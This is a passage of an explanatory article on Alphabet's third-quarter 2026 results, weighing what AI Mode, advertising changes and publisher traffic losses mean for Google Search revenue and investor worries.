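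Investors could still have had good reason to worry about search, because a lower growth rate matters more the longer it lasts. Revenue that grows by 17% a year more than doubles in five years, while at 12% it grows by about three quarters. For Google Search, that would mean a difference of more than $100 billion in fifth-year revenue. Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) attributed the fall mainly to weak advertising sales and lower revenue than expected.

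The worries about spending and about AI Mode overlap. An AI Mode answer takes more computing than a list of links because it runs many background searches, so Google could be paying more to answer a question while earning less from it.

Alphabet announced all of this at once, so nobody can say how much of the $482 billion each piece of news cost. But The National's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s record plunge revives AI fears* (2026) reported that other technology shares fell too. Most technology companies don't sell search advertising, so the wider fall fits doubts about the cost of AI better than disappointment with one Google product. Alphabet's shares had still not recovered by 2 December, when Silverio put them almost 6% below their level at the start of the year.

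### Has Google Zero come for Google?

The results could be read as a sign that the disappearing clicks behind publishers' fear of Google Zero were now hurting Google too. Betteridge (2026) made this argument in *Ten Blue Links “who’s afraid of the ten blue links?” edition*. In his account, Google worked for ten years to stop people leaving its site, and its AI now answers their questions using material that other people produced. The web is now adapting to life without visitors from Google, he argued, and that is hurting Google's revenue.

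The last step of this argument has little support so far. Schindler said AI Mode searches earned less, which is a different problem from websites withdrawing their pages. Reddit announced its login requirement on 29 October, four weeks after the quarter ended, and no large publisher appears to have blocked Google entirely. If many sites restricted access, Google's answers could get worse and people might use them less, but that would show up in later financial results.

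The comparison works better for clicks. Someone satisfied with a written answer has less need to click on a magazine article or a shop's advertisement. Google also places advertisements on many publishers' pages and takes a share of the income. It therefore loses a little money when a reader never reaches the article, though this loss does not appear under "Search & other".

Google was still faring much better than publishers. Publishers lost about a third of their visits from Google Search in 2025, while the number of Google searches rose. In the third quarter of 2026, People Inc.'s digital advertising revenue fell 8%, while Google's search revenue grew 12%. Google's equivalent of Google Zero would be people no longer coming to it with their questions. Silverio's finding that Google has a smaller share of a growing market is at most an early sign of that.

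Google also controls the page where the clicks are lost. It can add an advertisement to AI Mode, move it, charge more for it or show a list of links instead. The gardening magazine has no such control over an AI Overview that uses its advice on moss.

Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026) summarises another reason Newton expects Google to come out ahead. Google's answers keep more of the value on its own pages, so websites put their content behind logins and sell access to it. AI answers then depend increasingly on licensed material, which makes them more expensive to produce, but Google can afford this better than most of its challengers.

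The sums known so far support him. Reddit's contract is reportedly worth $60 million a year, which Google Search earns in about two hours. Licences would have to cost hundreds of times as much to make a noticeable difference to Google, whereas a new search company might struggle to pay for even one like Reddit's. Betteridge himself quotes Newton's judgement that "Google will be fine" and calls the sentence containing it the most accurate one about search this year.

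### What advertisers told the New York Times

On 19 November the New York Times reported that some advertisers were spending less on Google Search. *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) relays the example of Marshall Evans, who buys search advertising for small businesses. Over a year, Evans had cut one client's monthly spending from $2,000 to $500 and moved the money to Reddit and streaming services such as Tubi. He complained that AI takes up a large part of the results page.

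Evans's figure, a cut of three quarters, comes from a single client. Google's search revenue rose by 12% over a similar period, so other advertisers must have spent more. Small businesses may be leaving while larger ones pay higher prices, which would keep the total growing for a time, but one client's budget isn't enough to tell how common that is.

Landymore also repeats the newspaper's observation that search advertising had fallen below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. The share did fall, from about 55% a year earlier to just under 50%. But this is poor evidence that search is in trouble, because the main cause was the growth of Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI services to other companies. Fortune reported that Cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion. Without that growth, search's share would have risen slightly, to just over 56%.

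Landymore blames AI Overviews as well as AI Mode, arguing that people who get an answer at the top of the page don't scroll down to the ads. That is plausible for some searches, but Agarwal and Sen found no such effect on desktop computers. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, was more careful in his criticism. He told the Times that Google was turning an exceptionally good business into one without the same advantages, and that the change was harder than its managers had expected.

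### More advertisements and a missing button

Google has responded by putting more advertising into AI answers. Zacks, an investment research firm, describes two formats. Conversational Discovery ads let an advertiser reply to a detailed question with AI-generated text written for that question. Someone who asks AI Mode how to make a home smell fresher might see an explanation of why a particular fragrance would suit. Highlighted Answers are sponsored entries in an AI-written list, such as one language-learning app among several. Google is also adding AI-written product explanations to shopping ads elsewhere in Search.

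These formats could raise AI Mode's earnings because they let Google sell ads within an answer. They could also make readers trust the answer less. Google says Gemini writes the product explanations independently of the advertiser, but someone reading a list of apps still has to notice which entry an advertiser paid for.

Some advertisements may include a chat agent that lets customers ask the advertiser questions without visiting its website, the columnist Parmy Olson wrote for Bloomberg. A company that sells mowers may not mind as long as it sells the mower, but it would learn less about its customers, have fewer chances to sell them anything else, and depend more on Google to reach them. Olson described advertisers' reaction to the plans as a collective "freak-out".

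In early November several outlets suggested Google might be pulling AI Mode back. Rijo traced the story to one post on X from 30 October, in which a user, Len Raleigh, said the AI Mode button had disappeared from the search box in a private Chrome window. Raleigh called it "just a test" and still had AI Mode on other machines. The search journalist Barry Schwartz reported the post on 3 November but could not reproduce what it showed. Later reports left out his doubts, and one headline linked the test to the fall in Alphabet's shares.

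Google has not explained the missing button. It has been testing different ways to open AI Mode since 2025, so one user losing the button for one session is weak evidence of a change in strategy. In the same week, Google extended advertising in AI Mode to ten more countries, which it would be unlikely to do if it planned to withdraw the product. Haynes (2026) concluded in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search were becoming one product.

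Ordinary search results send publishers more readers than AI answers do, and they earn Google more per search. Publishers would therefore benefit if Google cut back on AI answers, but Google would benefit only if people kept using ordinary search instead of taking their questions to ChatGPT.
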